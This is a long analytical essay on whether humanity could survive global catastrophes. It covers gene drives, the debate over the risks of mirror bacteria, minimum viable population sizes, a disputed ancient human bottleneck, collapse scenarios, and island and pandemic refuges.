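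One way a population can survive a gene drive is called chasing. The drive eliminates the animals in one area and disappears with them. Animals without the drive then move in from nearby and multiply quickly, because they have the food and space to themselves. The drive may spread to them, but by then other areas are empty and animals without it can colonise those, so the population shrinks and moves around but persists.

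*Anopheles homing suppression drive candidates exhibit unexpected performance differences in simulations* found varied outcomes for drives aimed at malaria mosquitoes. Some eliminated the population immediately, and others did so only after a period of chasing. In other cases, chasing was still going after 1,000 generations, or the drive died out and the population recovered. Mosquito numbers fell whenever chasing occurred, but the size of the drop depended on the drive. A drive can therefore control a pest well but still be unlikely to exterminate it. *Modeling Control of Invasive Fire Ants by Gene Drive* likewise found that ants spread over continuous space kept a larger long-term population than well-mixed ants, and that the drive eliminated them in only a few runs.

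The protection that geographic spread gives against gene drives depends on animals staying fairly local. In *Slow and steady wins the race*, the drives failed less often as individuals moved farther, and failure became rare well before the population was completely mixed. The animals' reproduction rate mattered less. Long-range links also weakened the protection in Rauch and Bar-Yam's model of pathogens. In both models, separation seems to protect a species partly by leaving empty areas that survivors can recolonize.

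Gene drives are a poor parallel for a threat to humans because they spread only from parent to child. Even if a rare genetic change doubled its share of the population every generation, it would need about 20 generations to become a million times more common. If a mosquito generation lasts three weeks, that takes a little over a year. In humans, with 25 years to a generation, it takes 500 years, and people would probably notice and respond in that time. A drive also couldn't enter a community whose members had no children with outsiders.

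### The warning about mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the main case in which distance between people might not protect them. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and none could evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

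Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that such bacteria could do unprecedented harm. The 38 scientists included some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They had three main concerns:

- **Weak immune recognition.** Immune systems identify microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to recognise reversed ones.
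- **A broad host range.** Animals and plants rely on similar recognition, so the bacteria might infect a great many species.
- **Persistence in the environment.** The viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect or digest mirror ones.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

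*Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026), a more recent statement of the case for concern, argues that the danger from mirror bacteria would come from slow growth in a body that couldn't clear the infection. The bacteria would not need the specialised traits that ordinary pathogens use to cause disease, which would probably fail in mirror form anyway. The paper compares the body's failure to clear the infection with two inherited immune disorders that kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, though it describes the comparison as imperfect.

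If all this is right, mirror bacteria would not face the limits that saved the rabbits. Myxoma virus needed living rabbits, so a strain that killed them too fast spread less. A bacterium that could survive in soil or water and infect new hosts from there would lose little when a host died. Quarantine like Gunnison's would be of limited use, because wild animals could bring the bacteria in, just as they carried bird flu to remote islands in the far south. A place that escaped one arrival could be exposed again the next year. Cooper and Sweere expect many arrivals to fail, but think any population that took hold would be almost impossible to remove.

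The immune variation that Adalja relies on might also help less. Every human immune system uses molecules of the same handedness, so a mismatch with mirror bacteria would be a shared weakness that population size and geographic spread would not reduce. Infections in crops and livestock could also threaten people who never fell ill.

None of this shows that humans would die out. That would require the bacteria to flourish almost everywhere people can live, and then to kill nearly everyone or nearly everything people eat. Adamala and colleagues also consider a mirror bacterium that could infect fewer species and invade only some ecosystems. They rightly say that even this could do irreversible harm, but these limits are crucial to whether humans would go extinct. If some inhabited places were too cold, dry or poor in nutrients for the bacteria, people there might survive, as some Hawaiian birds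 do at elevations too high for malaria.

### What the critics doubt

The most basic doubt is whether mirror bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough, including inside animals, to support growth. After hosting a conference in June 2025, the Institut Pasteur in Paris reported that David Bikard, who heads synthetic biology there, agreed that current data suggest the bacteria could survive but said the environment might turn out to be toxic to them.

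Scientists at two Japanese meetings were more sceptical, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026). Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, noted that mirror bacteria couldn't acquire useful genes from ordinary life, a process behind many of the big jumps in bacterial evolution. Furusawa estimated that bacteria unable to make certain essential compounds would probably go extinct in the wild before evolving that ability, and suggested that the global threat was relatively low. This is a good argument about fragile organisms, but it applies less to hardier ones. A theoretical physicist at one of the meetings guessed, from intuition rather than calculation, that a single escaped mirror organism would have almost no chance of surviving.

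The immune evidence is also incomplete. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) point out in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that some ordinary bacteria have outer coats containing mirror-form building blocks, and that animals can make antibodies against them. They conclude that the immune system is "not completely defenseless", but wouldn't want to depend on whatever part of it still worked. Stamper (2026) reported in *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, a talk at an immunology meeting, that published studies mostly find weak responses to mirror proteins, or none. Many of those studies are old, however, and ordinary proteins may have contaminated their samples. Contamination would tend to make the response look stronger than it was, so it doesn't obviously favour the critics.

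Imperiale and Casadevall raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist unnoticed, since most microbes won't grow in a laboratory. If so, other organisms already survive alongside them. Imperiale and Casadevall have no evidence for this, and they still think the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

Other sceptics doubt that anyone will make mirror bacteria soon. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one expert said the threat deserved no concern because nobody had come close to creating such an organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, RAND, 2026) suggests that creating one might be possible in 10 to 30 years, while a leading researcher at one of the Japanese meetings thought that even 100 years might not be enough. A long delay would make the danger less urgent, but people would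 be no safer if someone eventually succeeded.

### Reviews and policy since the warning

The warning had an unusually quick effect. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Two of the 38 scientists reported this in Think Global Health and wrote that they knew of nobody still working towards mirror life. The Paris conference in June also concluded that nobody should create it. In July, UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

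Most of these bodies distinguish mirror organisms from individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make useful, long-lasting drugs. A UK government note on an expert meeting says the distinction matters for regulating dangerous work without stifling the rest. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of the molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It urged countries to agree on red lines well before anyone could cross them.

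There is less agreement on where those lines should go. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported in February that several American funders had refused to support attempts to create mirror life, but that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. At one of the Japanese meetings, most researchers resisted red lines that might cover their own work. Most also saw no problem with creating fragile, controllable mirror cells, provided they stayed in the laboratory.

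The number of reviews can make the scientific agreement look more independent than it is. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the warning, helped organise the Paris conference, sponsored the immunology session and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. Sweere works for the fund, and Cooper signed the original warning. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, and the workshop included a range of opinions. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists basic questions that remain unanswered, including whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, whether predators could eat them and how quickly an immune system would respond.

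Support for a ban is also weak evidence that someone expects extinction. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely supports a moratorium but isn't convinced that mirror life would end all life on Earth, according to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. A small chance of an irreversible disaster is reason enough to avoid making something with limited benefits. Thorstad could accept that reasoning and still demand much stronger evidence before expecting the disaster to happen.

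### Do trade-offs still bind a designed organism?

Furusawa's argument is part of a broader view that evolution and biology limit what any designer can achieve. Evolution is more likely to go in some directions than others, and some barriers are hard for it to cross. An organism that is good at one thing is usually worse at something else, and engineered traits last only as long as they help the organism's descendants spread. For example, Australians kept releasing the deadliest strain of myxoma virus, but milder strains replaced it.

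The opposing view is that design removes much of this reassurance, because a designer can start with an organism that evolution could never produce. Cooper and Sweere note that natural pathogens typically evade immune defences one at a time, under strong pressure from their hosts. Mirror bacteria would avoid several at once without having evolved to do so, and their hosts would have had no chance to evolve a defence.

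The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than ordinary ones, but claim they would also die much less often. A population grows when its birth rate b exceeds its death rate d, so the outcome depends on which rate falls further. To use invented numbers, suppose that an ordinary population is steady, with b and d both equal to 1, and that poor nutrition cuts b to 0.3 in the mirror version. The mirror population grows if the lack of predators cuts d to 0.2, but dies out if d falls only to 0.4. Nobody has measured the real rates in a natural environment.

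The myxoma story gives evidence both for and against expecting trade-offs to limit how deadly an engineered pathogen would be. Selection did limit the virus, but only over time. It favored strains that spread well, whether or not they were mild, and later strains became highly lethal again. Someone who expects trade-offs to hold will think that a designed disease would leave many survivors, while someone who doesn't will put more weight on the worst case. This may be one reason the experts and superforecasters in the forecasting tournament disagreed so much about engineered pathogens.

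Researchers can test some of the disagreement about mirror bacteria without making any. The Institut Pasteur and Cooper and Sweere both recommend studying ordinary bacteria in an environment of mirror-image nutrients. By symmetry, this should show how mirror bacteria would fare on ordinary nutrients. If the ordinary bacteria starved or were poisoned, Furusawa's side would have a much stronger case. If they grew well, Furusawa's side would lose its best argument, but researchers still wouldn't know how often predators and immune systems would kill mirror bacteria.

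Tests with harmless mirror molecules could help show whether the immune system would detect mirror bacteria and whether existing antibiotics would work against them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that checking immune detection should be the next priority, and that it shouldn't be hard with a laboratory and funding. The institute has drawn up a list of experiments that would not bring anyone closer to creating mirror life. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, while Cooper and Sweere expect some types to remain effective.

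*Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life* (Wang, 2026), another talk at the immunology meeting, described preliminary work in which mice made antibodies after receiving short mirror proteins attached to other molecules. Nobody has shown that such antibodies would protect an animal. Even if they did, a vaccine for people would leave crops and wild species exposed.

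## How many survivors would be enough?

If a catastrophe spared only a few islands or mountain towns, humanity's survival would depend on whether enough people lived there. Estimates of the number needed vary more than fiftyfold. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez assumes that 100 to 1,000 people would be enough. A fish study, *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes and their relationships with life history traits*, cites an analysis of 102 vertebrate populations in which the average minimum viable population was 7,316 adults. *Living on the edge*, which models how the Neanderthals disappeared, treats them as extinct once fewer than 5,000 remain. The forecasting tournament used a similar threshold for humans.

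### Why there is no single number

Apart from the chosen risk and time span, a minimum viable population depends on how fast the survivors multiply. The formula given earlier for isolated communities that found new ones works for individuals too. If births outnumber deaths, the chance that n people eventually leave no descendants is (d/b)ⁿ, where b is the birth rate and d the death rate. Solving for n gives the number of people needed:

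| Births per death | Needed for a 1% risk | Needed for a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 18 |
| 1.1 | 49 | 73 |
| 1.01 | 463 | 695 |

These numbers are too low for a real population because the model leaves out inbreeding, disasters and the need to find a partner. But in the model, slow growth can raise the minimum number of survivors needed almost fortyfold.

The time span matters most when a population isn't growing. Suppose births and deaths balance, at an average of one each per person per generation. In the same model, a group of 50 has less than a 1% chance of dying out within ten generations but a 61% chance within a hundred. According to *Integrating the underlying structure of stochasticity into community ecology*, the average time until a population dies out from chance variation in births and deaths rises exponentially with the number of individuals its habitat can support.

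Further disasters can outweigh all of this. A population that grows by 1% a year needs about 231 years to recover from a disaster that kills 90% of it. If such disasters happen more often than that, the population shrinks over the long run, whatever its initial size.

Some conservationists dislike the idea of a minimum population. Mark Schwartz, in a published review of Pertoldi and colleagues' *On the brink between extinction and persistence*, objected that the idea encourages managers to let a species fall to the lowest number that seems safe, where a mistake is particularly harmful. Treating 1,000 human survivors as a guarantee of recovery would be a similar mistake.

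### Breeding numbers and head counts

The best-known thresholds are genetic. In 1980 Franklin proposed the 50/500 rule, under which a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. A population has an effective size (Nₑ) of 50 if it loses genetic diversity at the same rate as an idealised population of 50 in which everyone has the same chance of becoming a parent. Inbreeding rises by about 1/(2Nₑ) per generation, or 1% when Nₑ is 50.

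Frankham and colleagues later proposed doubling both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. The lower number is meant to limit the loss of fitness from inbreeding to 10% over five generations, as *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time in the Critically Endangered Western Chimpanzee in Guinea‐Bissau* explains. Others, including Jamieson and Allendorf, think the original rule is enough, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation of Eurasian Otters*.

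Falling short of the long-term number doesn't mean a population is about to die out. Livestock breeds persist below it, though they have farmers to look after them. Hardly any breed reaches 1,000, and Sweden's Mountain cattle have an effective size of only about 130, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*.

Effective size is usually well below the head count because some adults have many children and others have none. An uneven sex ratio lowers it too, but less than one might expect. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives the formula

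Nₑ = 4 × women × men / (women + men)

With 70 women and 30 men, the effective size is 84. Even with 90 women and 10 men, it is 36.

To convert a head count, suppose that 3,000 of 5,000 survivors are adults. Across many species, the median ratio of effective size to the number of adults is about 0.24, which gives

3,000 × 0.24 = 720

That is above Franklin's long-term threshold and below Frankham's. Many writers use a ratio of 0.1 instead, which would give only 300. Waples argues that the lower figure comes from dividing one kind of average by another. In his example, a population whose true ratio is 0.4 in every generation appears to have a ratio of 0.11. The human ratio may be higher than 0.24, because humans mature late and late maturity tends to raise the ratio.

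### Small groups that grew and small groups that died

Rodriguez points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a founding population she puts at 350. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews show that the Ashkenazi founder event pre-dated the 14th century* later gave a less extreme estimate, an effective size of about 1,563 for some 20 generations from around 1,000 years ago. These founders lived in working societies and could trade with their neighbours, so their success is better evidence about genetics than about life after a collapse.

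In the failures Rodriguez describes, the explorers were fit and well supplied but lacked knowledge that local people had built up over generations. Genetics had little to do with these failures. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. The Burke and Wills expedition in Australia and the Narváez expedition in Florida also lost people to hunger and disease in places where local people lived well. In Australia the explorers ate nardoo, a desert plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless it is prepared correctly.

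Neanderthals are a harder case because they knew how to survive where they lived. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* simulated populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 members. When inbreeding was as harmful as it is in modern humans, only the populations of 50 were at risk from inbreeding and chance. The contrast with the 5,000 cut-off in *Living on the edge* shows how much a finding of extinction can depend on a number the modeller chose in advance.

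### Did human ancestors fall to 1,280?

*Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition* (Hu et al., 2023) makes the most dramatic claim about a small human population, that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. The estimate is based on the genomes of 3,154 living people. The method, called FitCoal, searches for the population history that best explains how many genetic variants are rare and how many are common.

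In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) noted that the signal appeared only in African populations. The ancestors of Africans and non-Africans belonged to the same population until less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should show up in both groups. Deng and colleagues then constructed a history with only a mild decline that predicts almost the same pattern of variants. When they ran FitCoal on the pattern from that history, it falsely inferred a severe crash, while two other methods produced estimates close to the true history. In *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found that a model without the crash fits the data better.

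Supporters of the proposed crash replied in July 2026. *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Hao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested FitCoal and a rival program, mushi, against ten billion simulations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that FitCoal calculated the expected pattern faster and more accurately. This would weaken the criticism if errors in mushi made the two histories look more alike than they are. But if the two histories do predict nearly the same pattern, a more accurate calculation may still not tell them apart.

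The fossil record is also a problem for the claim. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer says that if the climate change blamed for the crash was severe worldwide, it is surprising that the record doesn't show more of a gap everywhere.

This evidence makes the crash doubtful. If it happened, a very small population survived for nearly 5,000 generations, which would be encouraging. But those people already lived without farms or cities, and if they had died out, nobody would be here to study their genes. If the crash didn't happen, we lose a striking example for the dispersal argument, but we have no new reason to think small populations are more fragile.

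### How many children survivors would need

To grow, a population needs enough births as well as enough people. Demographers usually say that 2.1 children per woman keeps a population steady, but that figure assumes a population large enough for chance to average out. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold for avoiding extinction at about 2.7 for a family line that starts with one woman.

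In their model, the number of children varies randomly around an average, each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and nobody dies before having children. Even with an average of two children, 14% of women have none. The line ends when a generation has no males or no females. In 100 simulations with an average of 2.1 children, 94 lines died out within 20 generations, without ever reaching ten members. A surplus of girls lowers the threshold, and some evidence suggests that parents under severe stress have slightly more daughters.

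Cuaresma and colleagues describe extinction below 2.7 as certain, which is too strong, because the other six lines kept growing. We also can't infer much about larger groups from this threshold. If each line has a 6% chance of lasting, the chance that 100 separate lines all fail is about 0.2%, and families that can intermarry should do better.

Child deaths could threaten a group of survivors more than this kind of luck. The paper cites earlier work showing that where only 60% of children live long enough to become parents, women need to have an average of 3.3 children to replace the population. If a collapse cut that share to 40%, they would need to have about five.

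### Rodriguez's three collapses

Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. Her three scenarios start from a world population of 8 billion:

| Killed at first | Left alive | Other damage | Would extinction follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
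| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Much depends on how long survivors can live on leftover supplies while they learn to feed themselves, which she calls the grace period. Billions of people would use up the supplies in several months to a year, and she expects many of them to die fighting over what was left. Smaller populations would have longer. For 800,000 people, the supplies would in theory last at least 50 years even if the catastrophe destroyed 55% of the supplies, so food would spoil before it ran out.

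She also expects many survivors to already have the skills they need. The world has between one and two billion subsistence farmers, and she thinks that in the first scenario more than 50 million people could carry on without modern supplies. Others could learn from them or from books. She found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the knowledge the lost explorers had lacked, though applying it while hungry would be much harder than reading it.

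In the third scenario, survivors might be too scattered to have children together. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. For bands of 100, the area would be the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks they would meet within a generation, helped by roads, signal fires and supplies that would draw them to cities. The estimate ignores mountains and oceans and assumes that people want to be found.

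Her final check uses the rule for independent failure. For 800,000 survivors, it gives:

| Groups | Chance that a given group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers 99% far too pessimistic for a group of 10,000 and would go no higher than 90%. She admits that the calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, for instance by a cold spell that affects them all.

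Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 survivors (99.999% killed) and 8,000 (99.9999% killed). This threshold is far above her minimum of 100 to 1,000 because that minimum is based mainly on genetic diversity, and scattered survivors would also face failed harvests, storms and disease.

Her two main doubts are that shocks after the collapse might be worse or more frequent than she assumes, and that groups might avoid each other for decades out of fear of infection. She calls the work a first step and spent only about an hour on each of the main questions in the third scenario.

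Some readers thought Rodriguez was too pessimistic, and others thought she was too optimistic. One thought that half the population could easily keep the better half of the farms and power stations running, so the first scenario wouldn't cause a collapse. Another feared that workers would stay at home during such a deadly pandemic, and that desperate people might then hunt edible animals to extinction. A third pointed out that petrol goes off in three to six months, whereas she had allowed five years.

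### One group of 5,000 or fifty groups of 100

The prospects of 5,000 survivors depend heavily on how they are divided. By the earlier ratios, a group of 100 with 60 adults has an effective size of about 14. Inbreeding then rises by roughly 3.5% per generation, compared with 0.07% in a single group of 5,000. *Genetic load and extinction in peripheral populations* describes how harmful genes can become universal by chance in small isolated populations, which lowers births and shrinks the population further. A group of 100 also has fewer skills and could lose its only midwife in one bad winter.

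But a single disaster can destroy a single group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a local disaster has a 20% chance of destroying any given settlement, independently of the others. One settlement of 5,000 people then has a 20% chance of being lost, if nothing else threatens it. If those people instead live in fifty groups of 100, each group faces the same disaster and must also overcome the problems of being small. The chance that all fifty groups fail is 1.5% if each has a 10% chance of overcoming those problems, and 67% if each has a 1% chance. The two arrangements are equally safe when each small group's chance of overcoming them is about 4%.

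Scattering people is therefore safer unless small groups have almost no chance of surviving. Groups that live far enough apart to escape the same flood, but close enough to find partners in each other's villages, would get most of the benefits of both scattering and living together. However, an infectious disease could also spread between them.

### When the hazard does not end

All these estimates assume that the survivors can start to recover. Rodriguez excludes a second catastrophe, and she expects severe cooling to last ten years at most. An adversary, or a disease with a reservoir, could keep killing people for much longer.

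If deaths outnumber births everywhere, no starting population is large enough. If the number of survivors falls by 2% a year, a population of 8,000 is down to its last member after about 445 years. A population of 800,000, a hundred times larger, reaches that point after about 673 years, which is only about one and a half times as long.

Humanity could survive a lasting hazard if it were mild enough, or if some places escaped the worst of it. People in those places could have more births than deaths and eventually resettle other areas, even while the hazard continued elsewhere. Stored food or a prepared refuge might keep others alive for a while, but they would need somewhere to raise children afterwards.

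A large population can also last long enough for a hazard to end. If the 2% decline stopped after 300 years, the population of 8,000 would have fallen to about 19, and the population of 800,000 to nearly 1,900. If it went on for 500 years, even the larger population would be down to about 33 people.

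## Do planned refuges add protection?

People on a remote island may survive a catastrophe without preparing for it. A planned refuge must be designed to close before the danger arrives, stay closed until it passes, supply itself in the meantime, and leave its people able to rebuild. Remoteness helps a refuge close and stay closed, but it often makes supply and rebuilding harder because many remote places import much of what they use.

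Even a well-run country would find it difficult to close its borders in time. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, a study of border closure, advises island governments to assume a "relatively high possibility" that border controls will come too late or fail afterwards. Even a closure that fails can give a country time to prepare hospitals and vaccinate key workers. Reducing the number of travellers without closing the border achieves less. Modelling in *Small islands and pandemic influenza* suggests that relatively few island nations could keep pandemic influenza out that way.

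### The case for building refuges

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) reviews three papers that recommend building refuges. The economist Robin Hanson argues that some disasters might leave a population close to the minimum humanity needs to survive, so a small protected group could decide the outcome. Jason Matheny cites Hanson's view that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Karim Jebari compares refuges to the safety barriers that engineers use to contain a failure whatever its cause, and proposes self-sufficient underground refuges that always have people in them. Permanent occupation would solve the problem of closing a refuge in time, since its occupants would already be inside.

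A group of 100 is very small by the genetic standards described earlier, but a refuge's planners can choose its members. They could pick equal numbers of men and women, all young enough to have children. Existing bunkers were not planned this way. Mount Weather, an American bunker for keeping the government running after a nuclear attack, was originally all-male.

The formula for common causes gives another reason to build refuges. With 20 regions and a 1% chance of a common cause, the total risk of extinction was about 1%, and adding 20 more regions hardly changed it. Suppose that someone instead builds a refuge with a chance s of surviving the common cause and restarting the population. The risk from the common cause falls from c to

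c × (1 − s)

If s is 50%, the total risk drops to about 0.5%. One refuge that escapes the common cause half the time therefore reduces the total risk more than any number of extra regions that never escape it.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, consider refuges that don't depend on the Earth's surface, such as ones deep underground or in space, to escape as many common causes as possible. These are hard to run because people would need food without farmland, which the researchers suggest making chemically. An underground refuge would also have to get rid of its waste heat, perhaps by piping it into running groundwater or ice. Space refuges would be so expensive that they might have to share the cost with scientific or commercial missions. Baum and colleagues still think refuges show much promise.

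### How often a refuge would decide the outcome

Beckstead doubts that a refuge would matter in many catastrophes. It would make a difference only if a global catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilization recover when people outside could not. The chance of all three is the product of their probabilities, each calculated given that the earlier conditions are met. If these were 10%, 50% and 1%, for example, the refuge would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of making a difference.

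The third condition is the hardest to meet. Some proposed disasters, such as a physics accident that destroyed the planet, would kill people in refuges too. Others, such as earthquakes, would leave so many survivors elsewhere that nobody would need a refuge. Permanent damage to the environment would outlast a refuge's supplies. In the famine after an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war, a refuge would add very little to the people, food and skills remaining elsewhere.

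Beckstead knew of only two proposed scenarios in which people in a refuge might be the only survivors of a period of intense destruction: a pandemic designed to kill everyone, and a nuclear weapon designed to do the same. Even in the first scenario, it would be extremely hard for the pandemic to kill everyone outside the refuge.

The world already has many accidental refuges. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with about 4.5 months of food. More than 100 people can live on a nuclear submarine for over 90 days without surfacing, and uncontacted peoples need no supplies from outside. The more of these groups a catastrophe would spare, the less a new refuge adds. Beckstead thinks its most promising contributions are isolation and coordination, because a trained group that stayed out of the chaos might organise a recovery that scattered survivors could not.

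Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, reply that larger catastrophes are much rarer than smaller ones, so many of those that could kill everyone outside a refuge would be only slightly more severe than unprotected people could survive. If each step up in severity makes a catastrophe ten times rarer, 90% of the catastrophes that would kill everyone unprotected are less than one step past the survivable level, where a good refuge might save its occupants. This is a fair answer for hazards that vary smoothly in size. But it doesn't show that such catastrophes are likely, and it doesn't apply to hazards that leave the planet either habitable or uninhabitable, with nothing in between.

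Beckstead also considers only single catastrophes. Kemp expects extinction to come from several disasters in succession, and a refuge that seemed unnecessary after the first might matter more after the second.

### Two rankings of islands

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, have studied whole countries as refuges. Their 2020 paper, *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border, using published data on nine subjects covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. The rest, including wealthy islands such as Japan and Malta, were well behind.

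*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) added five factors and combined 14 international indices into a score between 0 and 1, which is not a probability of survival. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. According to a Newswise summary, Japan and Cuba came next, and the factors included education, military capability, climate vulnerability and health security.

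The order depends on how much weight each factor gets. If all 14 counted equally, the largest difference that any one of them could make would be 1/14, or about 0.07. That is also the gap between Australia and New Zealand. Now suppose that someone moves a share w of the total weight to a single factor on which a country scores x. Its new score is

(1 − w) × old score + w × x

If New Zealand were 0.3 ahead of Australia on that factor, the two countries would swap places once w passed about 19%. Someone who cared mainly about distance from other countries might easily give it that much weight. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson listed three questions for further research: how to choose the weights, how quickly each country could close its borders, and whether a smaller island such as Tasmania would be better.

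The same three led both rankings, so their place in the top three seems more certain than their exact order. But the second ranking extended the first, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

Boyd and Wilson also found that COVID-19 arrived later on islands with fewer annual visitors and on those farther from the nearest landmass. This fits the research on effective distance. Both are evidence that isolation can delay a disease's arrival, but not that it can prevent it.

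### Fuel, spare parts and trade

Even the best-placed islands depend on the rest of the world. Boyd and Wilson (2025) conclude in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* that New Zealand's geography, resources and society would help it through a global catastrophe, but that its greatest weakness is the loss of trade that almost any such catastrophe would cause. After a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, it could run out of fuel for farm machinery while a colder climate reduced harvests.

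New Zealand produces far more food than its people eat, but it imports all its diesel. Its farms also use imported seeds, fertiliser, chemicals and machinery, according to Wilson and Ragnarsson in *Resiliency Examples to Global Catastrophic Risk among Island Jurisdictions*. Japan and Great Britain have large manufacturing sectors but rely on imported energy and materials. A place can therefore score well on farming or industry and still be unable to sustain either one without imports.

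Some of these weaknesses could be fixed. Boyd and Wilson suggest fuel reserves for farming and transport, fuel made from local crops or wood, and cooperation with Australia on making vaccines. At least one New Zealand canola oil plant could perhaps switch to biodiesel. But a country can rank highly because it would suit the role of refuge, even if it has not prepared for it. Boyd and Wilson complain that the government's August 2025 draft on New Zealand's long-term resilience concentrated on familiar natural hazards and left out global catastrophes.

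These weaknesses are more likely to end an island's modern society than to kill everyone on it. If New Zealand lost 99% of its people, nearly 50,000 would remain. That is within the range where Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes likely, but she was considering scattered survivors, and these would all be in one country.

### Refuges that are not remote

China and Western Australia both kept COVID-19 rare for about two years, though neither is an island. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) uses these cases to argue that a refuge can be an ordinary, well-connected place. It distinguishes closed refuges, which have no contact with the outside, from open ones, which allow some contact and contain any resulting outbreaks.

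Their figures for deaths by 18 January 2022 include official counts and estimates meant to allow for unreported deaths:

| Place | Position in the 2021 island ranking | Official deaths per 100,000 | Estimated deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| New Zealand | 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Iceland | 3 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| Japan | 4 | 14.6 | 56.1 |
| Cuba | 5 | 73.6 | 110.4 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Top 10 | 228.4 | 339.9 |
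| Western Australia | Not ranked | 0.3 | No estimate |
| China | Not ranked | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| United States | Not ranked | 254.9 | 298.5 |

Trinidad and Tobago did almost as badly as the United States by the official count, even though it is an island and ranked in the top ten. China did far better, even though the pandemic began there and it has the world's longest land border. Outside observers suspected China of underreporting its deaths, but Baum and Adams think any underreporting doesn't change the overall result.

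Western Australia and China were both open refuges. Western Australia kept exporting iron ore, and mining made up 47% of its economy, so isolation hurt its economy less than it would have hurt one that depended on tourism. China used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, which critics called draconian. If a country of China's size survived a far worse pandemic, it would certainly have enough people left for humanity to continue, and it might also develop a vaccine for everyone else.

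The Omicron variant, which spread much more easily than earlier variants, tested both refuges in 2022. Cases rose in Western Australia shortly before it opened its border that March, but by then most people were vaccinated. Shanghai's lockdown was so strict that it caused food shortages. Baum and Adams concluded that an open refuge may not work against a disease as infectious as Omicron. China gave up its policy in December 2022.

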